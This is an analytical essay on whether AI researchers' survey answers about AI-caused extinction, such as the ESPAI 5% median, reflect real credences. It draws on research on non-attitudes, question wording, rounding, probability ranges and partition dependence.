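Converse tested the idea that some people hold stable opinions on a question and the rest answer at random. The term "non-attitudes" originally referred to these random answers. The idea fitted almost perfectly on the question he thought furthest from ordinary life, whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. He estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The idea fitted the other questions somewhat less well, and he supposed that a small third group had genuinely changed their minds on those. Answers were also much steadier among people who had raised the subject themselves elsewhere in the interview.

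Converse's interviewers went back to the same people, and only because of this could he see that individuals changed their answers while the totals stayed steady. ESPAI, the survey that produced the 5% figure, drew a new sample each time.

In "Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs" (1980), George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati reported asking local residents whether they agreed that the fictitious 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one.

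A person who distrusts Washington has some reason to favour repealing an act she has never heard of. She has no view of the act itself, but her answer may reflect her view of government. Similarly, a researcher who has never thought about extinction from AI may give a probability that reflects how she feels about the technology, or about the people who warn of it.

### Considerations at the top of the head

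Converse divided people into those with fixed opinions and those with none. Zaller and Feldman (1992) argued in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* that most people fit neither group. Like Converse, they started from evidence that people's answers change over time. In a 1980 panel, only 45% to 55% of Americans gave the same answer six months apart when asked about relations with Russia or the level of government services, compared with the roughly 30% expected by chance.

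Their theory is built on *considerations*, meaning reasons for favouring one side of an issue over the other. They propose that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues and have never had to reconcile them. A survey question prompts a quick, incomplete search of memory. Chance partly determines which considerations come to mind, but people are more likely to recall those they have thought about recently. Respondents then average these considerations and pick the option that fits. Someone who has thought about the issue a lot may average many considerations, but someone who rarely thinks about it and has an interviewer waiting may recall only one, which decides the answer.

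One of their respondents, a teacher, said in May that the government should spend more because the country faced an education crisis. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because government had grown too big, and did not mention education. The teacher was emphatic both times and showed no sign of doubt.

The teacher took part in a study designed to catch such shifts. Interviewers questioned 457 people about government job guarantees, government services and help for Black Americans in May 1987, and questioned 360 of them again in June. Immediately after each answer, they asked half of the sample what had gone through their minds. They asked the other half what the main ideas in each question brought to mind before letting them answer it. Over the two interviews, about three quarters of the people asked before answering showed some conflict on each issue, compared with between 36%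 and 48% of those asked afterward.

People's comments also tended to match their answers. When people explained their answers afterwards, the correlation between the direction of their comments and their answers was about 0.7 or 0.8. That probably overstates the support for the theory, because people asked to explain an answer they have just given tend to give reasons for it. When people commented before answering, the correlation was only about 0.4, but this is better evidence. Zaller and Feldman accept that neither correlation proves that the thoughts caused the answers.

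The stability of people's answers is a more demanding test. If people average over what comes to mind, those whose considerations all point one way should give the same answer when asked again, and those with an even mixture should do so about half the time. Among people who explained themselves after answering, those with an even mixture repeated their answer 50% to 59% of the time, depending on the issue, and those whose considerations all pointed one way did so 87% to 96% of the time. The pattern was weaker in the other group, which Zaller and Feldman attribute to errors in classifying the comments.

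The theory also explains why the order of questions matters. In a Cold War experiment, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. The share was 73% when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured. The earlier question had put fairness at the top of people's minds.

### How this differs from having no opinion

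A person with a non-attitude and a person with evenly balanced considerations will both change sides about half the time, so their answers look the same. But the second person has reasons she can state, and if four fifths of them favoured one side, about four fifths of her answers would too in the long run. Her answers vary around a stable average, which a survey can estimate by asking her often enough or by asking enough people like her.

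On a rival account, everybody has a fixed "true attitude", and their answers change because the questions are vague. Zaller and Feldman point to a woman who raised much the same considerations for and against job guarantees in both interviews, and so seemed to understand the question the same way, but still moved from the conservative answer to the liberal one. They think people more often take a question differently each time, as the teacher did, but they attribute this to what comes to mind, not to a fixed attitude that the question fails to capture. On their view, a person's considerations do have a centre, but she has never worked it out, and she holds it only in the sense that her reasons, taken together, lean that way.

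They wrote about choosing sides, but the idea also applies to probabilities. A researcher might have four thoughts about AI and extinction. She once found a paper on deceptive systems convincing, and that alone would make her say 20%. A colleague she respects is worried, which alone would make her say 10%. She also thinks that people would notice a dangerous system and switch it off, and that past panics about technology were mostly unfounded. Either of these alone would make her say 1%. The average of all four is 8%. But if she averages only the two that come to mind as she fills in the form, she will write 1%, about 5%, about 10% or 15%, depending on which two. Each answer would be sincere, but she would not have held that number before the survey.

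She is also unlikely to notice that her answer is unstable. Zaller and Feldman found that having conflicting thoughts within a single interview hardly predicted whether a person would later change her answer. The important conflict was between her thoughts in one interview and the next, as with the teacher, who saw only one side each time. So a researcher's confidence that she believes 5% is poor evidence that she would have written 5% last month.

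Less politically informed people who had to stop and think before answering gave less stable answers than those who answered in the normal way. On job guarantees, the correlation between their May and June answers was 0.45, against 0.68 for the others. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected people who stopped to think to draw on more considerations. Experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson similarly found that people's stated attitudes predict their behaviour less well after they list reasons for them. When listing reasons, people tend to bring up what is easy to put into words and leave out feelings that usually guide them.

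The result is hard to interpret because of an unintended difference between the two versions of the questions. The normal version let people say that they had no interest in the issue, and the stop-and-think version did not. Among the least informed, 38% declined to give an opinion in the normal version and only 4% in the other, so the normal version had already lost many of the people with the shakiest views. This difference is more informative about the extinction figures than the result itself, because nearly all of the least informed respondents gave an opinion when they had no explicit way to decline, and ESPAI's compulsory question about long-run impacts didn't offer one either.

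### When the answer is a number

People have new ways to answer without much of a view when a survey asks for a probability. In surveys about unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer, a surprising number of people say 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this to how the surveys collected answers. The excess appeared when people had to come up with a figure themselves, and vanished when they chose from a scale with marked options. Some people seem to have said "fifty-fifty" to mean that they had no idea, not that the event had a 50% chance of happening.

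Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, treated surplus answers of 50% as contaminating the data and worked out ways to redistribute them over the rest of the scale. In health surveys, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring subjective probabilities*, found fewer 50s with a visual scale than with an open question.

When people answer 50% to a question about breast cancer, they can mean "who knows?" Hardly any AI researchers who have no idea how likely extinction is will answer 50%, because it would look like a prediction of doom. They might instead answer 5% to mean "probably not, but who knows?" That answer would express a fairly stable attitude, even though the researcher had not compared 5% with 2% or 10%.

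**Pull towards the middle.** In "Cognitive Uncertainty" (2023), the economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber gave people probability problems that have a correct answer, then asked how sure they were that their own answer was close to it. The less sure people were, the closer their answers were to the middle of the scale, so they overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones. Enke and Graeber found the same pattern in people's expectations about inflation and the stock market.

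In their model, a person's answer is a weighted average of what her reasoning suggests and a default she would fall back on if she had no information:

answer = *w* × (what her reasoning suggests) + (1 − *w*) × (default)

The weight *w* falls as a researcher becomes less sure of her reasoning. For a question with two possible outcomes, the default is about 50%. If her reasoning suggests a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from AI, but she gives that reasoning a weight of only 0.9, her answer is 0.9 × 0.0001% + 0.1 × 50%, which is almost exactly 5%.

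Someone whose reasoning gave a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would still write 5% if she gave a tenth of the weight to a default answer of 50%. This is a problem for Grace's argument that nobody whose real guess was one in a million would write 5%. But one in a million may not have been her real guess. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that her reasoning is worthless, she shouldn't be that confident of survival, and 5% might summarize what she believes better than the figure her reasoning produced.

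AI researchers' weight may not be 0.9, and the default also depends on the question. When Enke and Graeber described the same problem as having ten possible outcomes instead of two, people's answers fell, as expected if the default had dropped towards 10%. ESPAI's long-run question has five outcomes, so the default would be about 20%, and the same researcher would write 2%.

People also round their answers. In "Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys" (2010), Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari used all of a person's answers to infer how coarsely that person rounds. Their data came from the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of Americans over 50 that asks for many probabilities in one sitting. If someone only ever answers 0, 50 or 100, their 50 could mean anything from 25 to 75. If all their answers are multiples of 5, their 5 probably means something between 2.5 and 7.5.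 If they answer 3 to one question and 62 to another, their 5 probably means 5.

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari found in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* that about half of respondents rounded more finely near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the reverse. This is mildly encouraging for the extinction questions, because people evidently can tell 1% from 5% even if they don't distinguish 45% from 50%. Each ESPAI respondent gives about twenty numbers, so researchers could infer AI experts' rounding habits in the same way.

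Manski and Molinari pointed out that people round for two reasons. Some have an exact figure in mind and round it because that is quicker to say, while others have nothing more exact to report. Either might answer 30%, and the only way to tell them apart is to ask a further question.

### Asking whether the number was exact

*Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2022), by Pamela Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, reports on a short module they added to the Health and Retirement Study in 2016 for people who had never been diagnosed with dementia and did not live in a nursing home. They analysed answers from 1,255 of these people. The interviewer explained in one sentence what dementia is, then asked, "what is the percent chance that you will develop dementia sometime in the future?"

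When respondents gave a number, the interviewer asked whether it was exact or whether they were rounding or approximating. Those who said they were rounding could then answer again without rounding, or give a range if they were uncertain. When respondents said they didn't know, the interviewer asked whether they meant that they were uncertain about the chances, and if so let them give a range too.

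The answers depended on what people had said at first:

| First answer | Respondents | Exact | Rounded, then gave one number | Range | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 206 | 73% | 8% | 16% | 3% |
| 50% | 233 | 28% | 24% | 48% | 1% |
| Anything else | 816 | 27% | 13% | 54% | 6% |
| All | 1,255 | 35% | 14% | 47% | 4% |

Nearly half of the sample, then, had only a range to offer when the interviewer allowed one. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and a tenth of the ranges were 80 points or wider. Yet hardly anyone had volunteered a range at the start of the module, when the interviewer asked for a number. People who have only a range in mind will still give a single figure if a form asks for one, and readers can't tell this from the figure.

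People who first answered 50% were about as likely as others to settle on a range, and their ranges were typically no wider. This is evidence against reading 50% as "no idea", at least in this sample. Members of the Health and Retirement Study have answered such questions every two years, and practice may have taught them to use the scale to express probabilities.

Answers of 0% were the firmest, and almost three quarters of the people who gave one said they meant exactly zero. Nobody over 50 can be sure of never developing dementia, so these people were probably ruling the possibility out rather than calculating its probability.

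People's first number was often a poor guide to the range they gave next. Of the 442 people who gave a number and then a range, 31% gave a range that did not contain their number, and about half of those ranges missed it by more than 10 points. When people gave a range first and then a single number, over 90% picked a number inside the range. The first number also tended to be too high when the final answer was very low. The eight people who gave a number, said it was rounded and finally settled on 0 had first answered 16% on average. That group is tiny, but the direction matches what Enke and Graeber's account predicts.

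Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari treat the second answer as the person's true belief and the first as a hasty approximation to it. They admit that they cannot check this, and that the follow-up questions may have led people to revise their beliefs. A range that excludes the number given a minute earlier is also what we would expect if the respondent made up both answers on the spot. Letting people give a range also can't detect a non-attitude, because a person with no view can make up two numbers as easily as one. Only about 2% of those who gave ranges chose 0 to 100, the honest answer for someone with nothing at all to go on.

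Two further results suggest that many of the ranges reflected real uncertainty. The module asked people how likely they were to buy long-term care insurance, then asked again on the assumption that they knew whether they would get dementia. The share giving a range fell from 42% to 25% when they assumed they would not get dementia, and to 17% when they assumed they would. If people had given ranges out of habit or laziness, we would not expect the share to fall when they had more information.

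The second result concerns plans to buy insurance. Among people who had a single figure in mind, each extra percentage point in their expected chance of dementia was associated with a 0.15-point higher chance of planning to buy insurance. Among people who had a range in mind, the first number they gave was unrelated to their insurance plans, but each extra point at the top of their range was associated with an increase of 0.12 to 0.19 points. These estimates are rough and concern intentions, not purchases. If they hold, people with ranges had beliefs that were relevant to their plans, but the interviewer had to let them give a range to capture those beliefs.

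### From older Americans to AI researchers

AI researchers should give better answers than the people in these samples because they know the technology and are used to probabilities. Zaller and Feldman's theory implies that knowledge makes answers steadier, since a person who averages ten considerations will answer more consistently than one who recalls a single headline. Later panel studies found that politically informed people do give steadier answers.

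But the knowledge has to be relevant to the question. Converse found that people held firm views on some issues and not others, and that these issues differed from person to person. Someone might have firm views on race and none on foreign aid. Knowing how to train a language model gives a researcher many considerations about what such models can do next year, but far fewer about whether governments would respond in time or whether people could recover from a loss of control.

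*Communicating Uncertainty*, by Baruch Fischhoff in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a survey that is a closer comparison. In October 2005, he and his colleagues asked experts in public health and experts in technology how likely the H5N1 bird flu virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. The public health experts mostly gave low probabilities, and the technology experts generally gave higher ones. Both groups were highly educated and at ease with numbers, so the gap must come from what they knew or had heard about flu. On extinction, an AI researcher is partly like the public health experts and partly like the technology experts.

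People who are good with numbers don't necessarily have an exact number in mind. In the dementia study, more educated respondents were less likely to say they had rounded and more likely to give a range. Among those who gave ranges, people who scored higher on a test of cognition gave ranges almost 7 points wider. Skill with numbers may mostly help people see how imprecise their own estimates are. So AI researchers probably use "fifty-fifty" less loosely than the general public, but they may well be at least as likely to have a range in mind.

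Because human extinction has no precedent, researchers are also less likely to have a precise probability in mind. Many people over 50 have watched a parent or friend develop dementia, and medical estimates of the lifetime risk run from about 14% to 37%, depending on age, sex and method. Respondents could draw on all this, yet nearly half could not settle on one figure. A researcher considering extinction from AI has only arguments and analogies. If missing information widens people's ranges, hers should be wide relative to the number she writes, and the range behind a 5% could easily run from well under 1% to 20% or more.

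A lack of precedent might instead lead people to dismiss the event altogether, as some of the older Americans seem to have dismissed dementia. In that case, the researchers who write 0% would have the most settled attitudes, and those who write small positive numbers would be less sure what they think.

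## What changes when the question is reworded

AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to different wordings of several survey questions. The groups should otherwise be alike, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference. Some wordings describe different events, and logic determines which answer should be higher. Others describe the same event in two ways, and a researcher who has thought through the probability should give the same answer to both.

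### Three versions of the extinction question

In 2023, each respondent got one of three versions of the extinction question: the general one, one that named human inability to control AI as the cause, or one limited to the next 100 years. Everyone also answered the five-outcome question. Grace and colleagues report these results:

| Question | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
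| General version | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" among five outcomes | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The median probability for the loss-of-control version of the question was twice that for the general version, though no one can coherently consider loss of control more likely than the general outcome. The general version covers loss of control as well as other ways AI could end humanity, such as a terrorist group using AI to design a virus while the AI does exactly what the group wants.

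The two groups' answers differed less than the doubled median suggests. Few people write 7% or 8%, so a median is unlikely to fall between 5% and 10%. Among those who got the general version, 53% wrote less than 10%, and the median was 5%. Among those who got the loss-of-control version, 49% wrote less than 10%, and the median was 10%. That four-point difference was enough to double the median, and with samples of this size, chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in ten.

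In 2022 the medians were also 5% for the general version and 10% for the loss-of-control version, which makes chance a slightly less plausible explanation. But only 149 people answered the general version and 162 the loss-of-control version. If 48% of researchers would write 10% or more whichever wording they saw, samples that small would still give a lower median for the general version about one time in five.

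If the difference is real, psychologists have a good explanation for it. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported asking some students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people the following year, and others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. Estimates were higher for the earthquake version, about 3.1% against 2.2%, even though any flood it describes would also count in the broader question. Naming a cause makes an event easier to imagine. Similarly, the words "inability to control" may give a researcher a reason for worry that she would otherwise have had to think of herself. If she had already thought her probability through, she would have taken that reason into account.

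The 100-year version also covers only part of what the general version covers, so it should get lower probabilities, and it did. The share of respondents giving at least 10% was six points lower, a difference that chance would produce only about one time in a hundred. The drop should be modest, because respondents as a group put even odds on high-level machine intelligence by 2047, so someone who fears it would expect most of the danger within a century. Among these three questions, this is the best sign that respondents took in what they were reading.

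In its FAQ, AI Impacts combines the versions into one result. It argues that if some people give at least 5% to extinction within a century, and others give at least 5% to extinction from one specific cause, then the whole group must put the chance from any cause at any time at 5% or more. This inference is valid if the group's answers are coherent. But by the same reasoning, the 10% median for loss of control implies that the group puts the general risk at 10% or more, yet the 1,321 people who got the general version had a median of 5%.

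Grace and colleagues call the similarity of the answers "robust evidence" that most AI researchers saw a non-trivial risk. The strength of this evidence depends on what varied between the versions. They differed in the cause and the time limit, which ought to affect the answer at least a little, but all of them used the same phrase about extinction and disempowerment and asked for a number between 0 and 100. Someone with a considered belief should give much the same probability in another number format, but AI Impacts did not vary the format. We would expect similar medians if researchers had stable beliefs, but also if most people put a small round percentage in any box marked "extinction".

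### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

The five-outcome question is a harder test, although its median was the same 5%. Its worst outcome is broader than extinction, and respondents have to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Both features should raise the probability they give. A researcher who doubts that such machines will ever exist should give a lower probability on the general extinction question, and nobody has much reason to give a higher one.

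Respondents gave a higher probability to human extinction than to an "extremely bad" outcome, even though extinction is one example of such an outcome. The mean was 16.2% on the general extinction question and 9% for "extremely bad". The share of respondents giving at least 10% was also higher on the extinction question, at 47% compared with 38%.

These shares show that some individuals were inconsistent. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so about 38% of the people who got the general version must have given "extremely bad" outcomes 10% or more. Since 47% of them gave extinction 10% or more, at least 9%, or roughly 120 of the 1,321, gave extinction 10% or more after giving all extremely bad outcomes together less than 10%. For the loss-of-control version, the minimum is 13%. The true numbers are higher if anyone gave extremely bad outcomes 10% or more but extinction less than 10%.

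A few of these people may have had a reason, such as thinking that cruder AI, short of high-level machine intelligence, is the greater danger, or that permanent disempowerment would not be so bad. Others may have become more worried during the survey, since the five-outcome question came early and the extinction question came at the end, with other questions about the future of AI in between. That would fit Zaller and Feldman's theory that people answer from whatever is on their minds, and it would mean the probabilities were not very settled to begin with.

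The way a survey question divides up the possible outcomes may also affect the probabilities people give. In a 2005 paper in *Management Science*, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen called this effect *partition dependence*. They proposed that people who have to spread probability over a list of possibilities start by giving each one an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. They found the effect in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis also showed it.

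An equal share for each of ESPAI's five outcomes is 20%, which works like the default in Enke and Graeber's model. Suppose AI Impacts had split the worst outcome into two boxes, one for extinction and one for permanent disempowerment. Equal shares across the six boxes would then put 33% on those two together. A researcher with a considered credence of 5% would divide her 5% between them, but one who starts from equal shares and adjusts would probably end up with more than 5% in total. AI Impacts has used the same five outcomes in every published round of ESPAI, so we can't tell from its results how much the choice of boxes matters.

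Partition dependence can explain anywhere from none to all of a researcher's 5% answer. If she gives a quarter of the weight to an equal split, which puts 20% on each outcome, she will answer 5% even if she thinks the true chance is zero. If she gives the equal split a tenth of the weight, her 5% corresponds to an underlying estimate of 3.3%.

The effect would also help explain why the extinction question got a higher mean. That question has only two possible outcomes, so the equal share is 50%. If respondents on average gave 24% of the weight to equal shares and had an underlying mean of 5.5%, their mean answers would be:

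- five outcomes: 0.76 × 5.5% + 0.24 × 20% = 9%
- extinction or not: 0.76 × 5.5% + 0.24 × 50% = 16.2%

This fits both means, but it can't describe every respondent. Anyone who gave 24% of the weight to 50% would write at least 12% for extinction, and 53% of respondents wrote less than 10%. If a pull toward equal shares explains the difference, it must have been strong for a minority and weak or absent for the rest. That minority might include people who write 50% when they have no idea. They can do that when there is a single box, but when they have to fill five, they are more likely to write 20% in each.

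Comparing each person's two answers would show much more than comparing groups. Grace and colleagues do not report that comparison, but their anonymized data are public. Answers of 5% and 10% could be rough versions of one opinion, but 2% and 40% would be hard to reconcile with any belief held throughout the survey. The comparison would be especially useful if it separated respondents by how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If answers were more consistent among those who had thought a lot about them than among those who hardly had, carefully considered probabilities probably exist, but mainly among the former.

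### Larger swings in the timing questions

The same researchers' forecasts of when AI will reach certain milestones varied far more with the wording. AI Impacts used two formats to ask when high-level machine intelligence would be feasible. It asked 875 people how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked 837 others for the probability within 10, 20 and 40 years. Anyone with a definite view could describe the same probability curve in either format.

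People who supplied the years reached a 50% chance in 2040, after 17 years, while those who supplied the probabilities reached it in 2057, after 34 years. Both dates come from averaging curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to individual answers, so they need not match any typical person's view. But because the groups were random, the difference between them still has to come from the format. This 17-year gap was larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast had moved since 2022, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The format had also pushed the dates in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

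Describing the milestone differently had an even larger effect. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence by *tasks*, but it asked a separate group of 774 people when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do all tasks, they should be able to do all occupations. But the combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, about 70 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

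Grace and colleagues say they don't know why forecasts differ between the questions about tasks and occupations, but they note two differences in how the questions were asked. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people forecasting occupations had first given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. The earlier questions seem the likelier cause. Someone who has just thought about surgeons and the hardest job to automate has more concrete obstacles in mind than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. If so, researchers were working out their forecasts from what the previous few questions had brought to mind.

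AI Impacts also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress in a straight line gives a median of 19 years until their area reaches human level, compared with 24 years from the direct question about tasks and 93 from the one about occupations.

AI Impacts asked 1,329 respondents how much society should prioritize AI safety research. Half of them saw an additional example of such research, on reducing bias in AI models, but the two halves gave almost the same answers. Respondents chose from five options between "much less" and "much more" instead of giving a number. AI researchers may well have firm attitudes about AI risk that they can express in words, while their numerical forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked.

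About 200 respondents, roughly one in thirteen, gave at least one impossible set of timing answers, in which the probability fell over time. If machines can do a task by 2033, they can still do it in 2043, so the probability can only rise or stay the same. Grace and colleagues give the number of these respondents as 206 in one part of their methods appendix and 196 in another. They removed the impossible answers, which made up about 3% of the total. On other questions, some of the same respondents gave three probabilities that added up to 100%, as if the three dates were rival options. These respondents had probably misread the question or were hurrying, so their errors are weak evidence about whether they had a view.

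The errors in the timing answers show how many hasty answers may remain in the extinction data. A careless timing answer can be detected when someone's three probabilities for successive dates contradict one another, but this check doesn't work for extinction because people gave only a single number. Grace and colleagues removed only two extinction answers, which were below 0 or above 100. If people were as careless with the extinction questions as with the timing questions, nearly all of their mistakes are still in the results.

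### One in thirty million

The most dramatic wording experiment on extinction surveyed college graduates, not AI researchers. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and people with a record of accurate short-run forecasts estimated the chances of various catastrophes. For comparison, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%, between the figures of the tournament's forecasters and its AI experts.

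The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different form. The form began with ten events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents filled in the X in "1 in X" for each catastrophe. The median for human extinction by 2100 was now 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

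In *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the institute's research director Ezra Karger said that people who give a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. The examples were meant to help with that. He had been struck by how close the public's first answers were to those of the experts and forecasters, and he said the second answers "should give you pause" about the experts' numbers too.

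The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the number, so it can't show which mattered. The examples probably mattered a good deal. In later work, the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and Karger reported that several people picked the rarest one that remained. He suggested that they may have misjudged the size of the probabilities, or that they were "just trying to tell you that they think the risk is very low".

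On that account, the respondents' attitude hardly changed between the two forms. They thought extinction was very unlikely but not impossible, so they chose a number near the bottom of the scale. On a percentage scale, that is 1% or 2%. Everything from one in a hundred to one in a billion lies below that, in the last hundredth of the scale, and most people never consider answers in that range. On a list that ends with events rarer than a fatal lightning strike, the bottom is somewhere around one in millions. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarizes extensive research in which people overestimate the probability of rare events and avoid answers close to 0 or 1. Asking for a percentage encourages both habits.

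Karger gives an example of how little a percentage can mean. A *New York Times* podcast asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. By his account, she replied that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk. Asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15%.

The college graduates' 1 in 30 million is not a reliable measure of what they believed. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from asteroids and comets alone at about one in a million over a century. The graduates' figure for extinction from all causes by 2100 was far lower, at 1 in 15 million. Few of them can have meant that nuclear war, engineered diseases, AI and everything else together are less dangerous than asteroids. The list of examples in the second form seems to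 have influenced answers at least as much as the percentage scale did in the first.

People can have real beliefs about a subject even when their answers depend strongly on how the question is asked. In *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, Goldstein and Rothschild (2014) controlled what information each participant saw, so they knew the right answers. Participants' sense of the probabilities could be highly accurate, but it looked much less accurate when they answered direct questions about the distribution than when they built the whole distribution in a graphical interface. However, these participants had just seen the data, and there are no comparable observations from which people could have learned the odds of extinction.

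In the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger also described a large experiment, led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, that may lead to better ways of asking about small probabilities. It uses rare events whose frequency is roughly known, such as deaths from lightning, and compares how accurate people's answers are when the question takes different forms. By September 2024, the team had forecasts from only a few hundred people, but some forms were already doing better than others. AI Impacts could use the results to choose a form, but they would not show whether a given respondent has a credence about extinction, because a form that works for lightning relies on people having some idea of how often lightning kills.

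### Grace's defence of the 5%

In the FAQ, Grace discusses the college graduates and asks whether researchers who write 5% might mean something far smaller. She thinks this is unlikely to be a big problem and gives four reasons.

Grace argues that nobody whose real guess was one in a million would arrive at 5%. The experiment doesn't necessarily refute this, even though the median answer from the same graduates fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, because the medians don't show who changed their answers. Nearly half of the graduates could have written less than 2% at first. If all of them later wrote a minute probability, only a few of the others had to do the same for the median to fall that far, and almost everyone who had first written 2% or more could have kept their answer. Grace's reply may therefore hold even for the graduates, but checking this would require each person's two answers.

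Her next argument, and her strongest, is that many respondents gave higher answers, such as 10% or 50%. Even if 5% is a clumsy way of writing a minute probability, it would be odd if all of these higher answers also meant something tiny. It would also be odd if many people truly thought the risk was above 10% and hardly anyone thought it was around 5%. Between 38% and 51% of researchers gave 10% or more, depending on the question, and it is not credible that they all meant a far smaller number. Some of the 50% answers may stand for "no idea", but that is also different from thinking the risk is negligible.

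Grace writes that she wouldn't be surprised if many of the 0% and 1% answers really stood for tiny fractions of a percent, but that this is irrelevant to the median. That is true as long as the people who answered 5% would still do so on a form with smaller numbers. On the five-outcome question, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%. If such a form led all of them to give a minute probability, only another 8% of all respondents would have to switch from 5% to a minute probability to make the median minute too. A change of format could therefore easily overturn the finding that the median researcher says 5%, even if more than a third still said at least 10%.

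Grace also points out that, as far as she knows, the effect has been observed only once and is extreme and surprising. Highly quantitative people may not show it, and even if they did, the lower answers might not be more reliable. The institute's later work with a shorter list makes the effect look less like a fluke, although Karger described it only briefly. He said in 2024 that nobody at the institute had yet tried the new form on experts or on the tournament's forecasters, so Grace's point about the sample still stood. AI researchers are surely better with numbers than the average graduate, and I expect their answers to move less. But their answers to the timing questions moved by a factor of two when AI Impacts switched between asking for years and asking for probabilities, so being good with numbers hasn't made them immune to rewording.

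Which answer is more reliable matters for forecasting, but not for deciding what respondents believed. A person who gives 2% on one form and 1 in 30 million on another, with no new information about AI in between, did not have a considered credence of 2%, even if 2% turns out to be the better forecast.

Her last reason is that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought more about AI risk should give lower numbers, because they would have already met such examples. Instead, they give similar or somewhat higher ones. That is some evidence that people still give the higher numbers after reflection, at least among those who have thought about the risk. But as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, people may think a lot about the risk because they were already worried. And people who read about AI risk seldom compare it with lightning strikes or presidential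 births unless someone gives them a list of such events.

### Trying it on researchers

AI Impacts could test how much AI researchers' probabilities depend on the way the question asks for them. About 2,640 people answered one of the extinction questions in 2023. A sample of that size could be divided into four groups of about 660, all given the general version of the question. One group would get the usual percentage box, another the same box after a list of rare events, a third "1 in X" without the list, and the last "1 in X" with it. This would separate the effect of the examples from that of the format, which the experiment on college graduates could not do. Lists with different endings would be worth adding, such as one whose lowest probability is the lifetime risk of dying in a car accident, to see whether researchers also choose the last item.

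If the median stayed near 5% in all four groups, it would be hard to argue that the number comes from the percentage scale. A drop to one in a few hundred would be more ambiguous, because a researcher whose credence ranges from 0.1% to 20% could write 5% on one form and 1 in 500 on another without changing her mind. A median of one in a million, far below that range, would mean that many researchers had written down a percentage without any definite sense of its size.

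AI Impacts could learn still more by asking each person two versions of the question, some pages apart, and then showing both answers to anyone whose numbers disagreed. That would give people a chance to reflect, which a 16-minute survey rarely does. Someone who had written both 5% and 1 in 100,000 might say that the 5% was careless, or that the list had misled her, and explain why. She might also say that she can't choose between them.

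## What researchers say about their own numbers

Comparing answers to differently worded questions shows how much the wording affects them, but not what a respondent who wrote 5% had in mind. Researchers can say something about that themselves. AI Impacts asked its respondents how much they had already thought about the subject, others have interviewed researchers or tested their knowledge of the arguments, and a few well-known figures have publicly explained their own probabilities.

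### Respondents who had hardly thought about it

In the 2023 survey by AI Impacts, respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median for extinction as everyone else. The median therefore was not the product of people who think and worry about the subject a lot, but this result doesn't show how respondents arrived at their answers.

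The 5% figure may be robust. AI researchers work among people who talk about AI, and someone who has had a few conversations about the topic may have picked up roughly what better-informed colleagues think. If so, the 5% is a real credence, just as most people are really confident that smoking causes cancer even though they learned it from others. But the survey then contains far fewer independent judgments than respondents.

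Or 5% may be what people write when asked about a remote disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed college graduates who did not work in AI, and on a percentage scale they gave similarly small round numbers. A researcher who had never considered the question could arrive at 5% the same way, without using her knowledge of AI.

The second explanation is more convincing for the people who answered "very little", since people who can't remember thinking about a subject probably aren't repeating a colleague's opinion of it. Borrowing is more plausible for those who answered "a little". Grace's FAQ gives a single median for both groups, so it doesn't show whether the groups differed.

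A control question would help separate the explanations. ESPAI's extinction questions are all about AI, but AI Impacts could also ask for the chance that an asteroid will cause human extinction. A respondent who answered 5% to both would tell us very little about AI. Someone who answered 0% for the asteroid and 5% for AI would at least think AI is the greater danger, however rough the figures.

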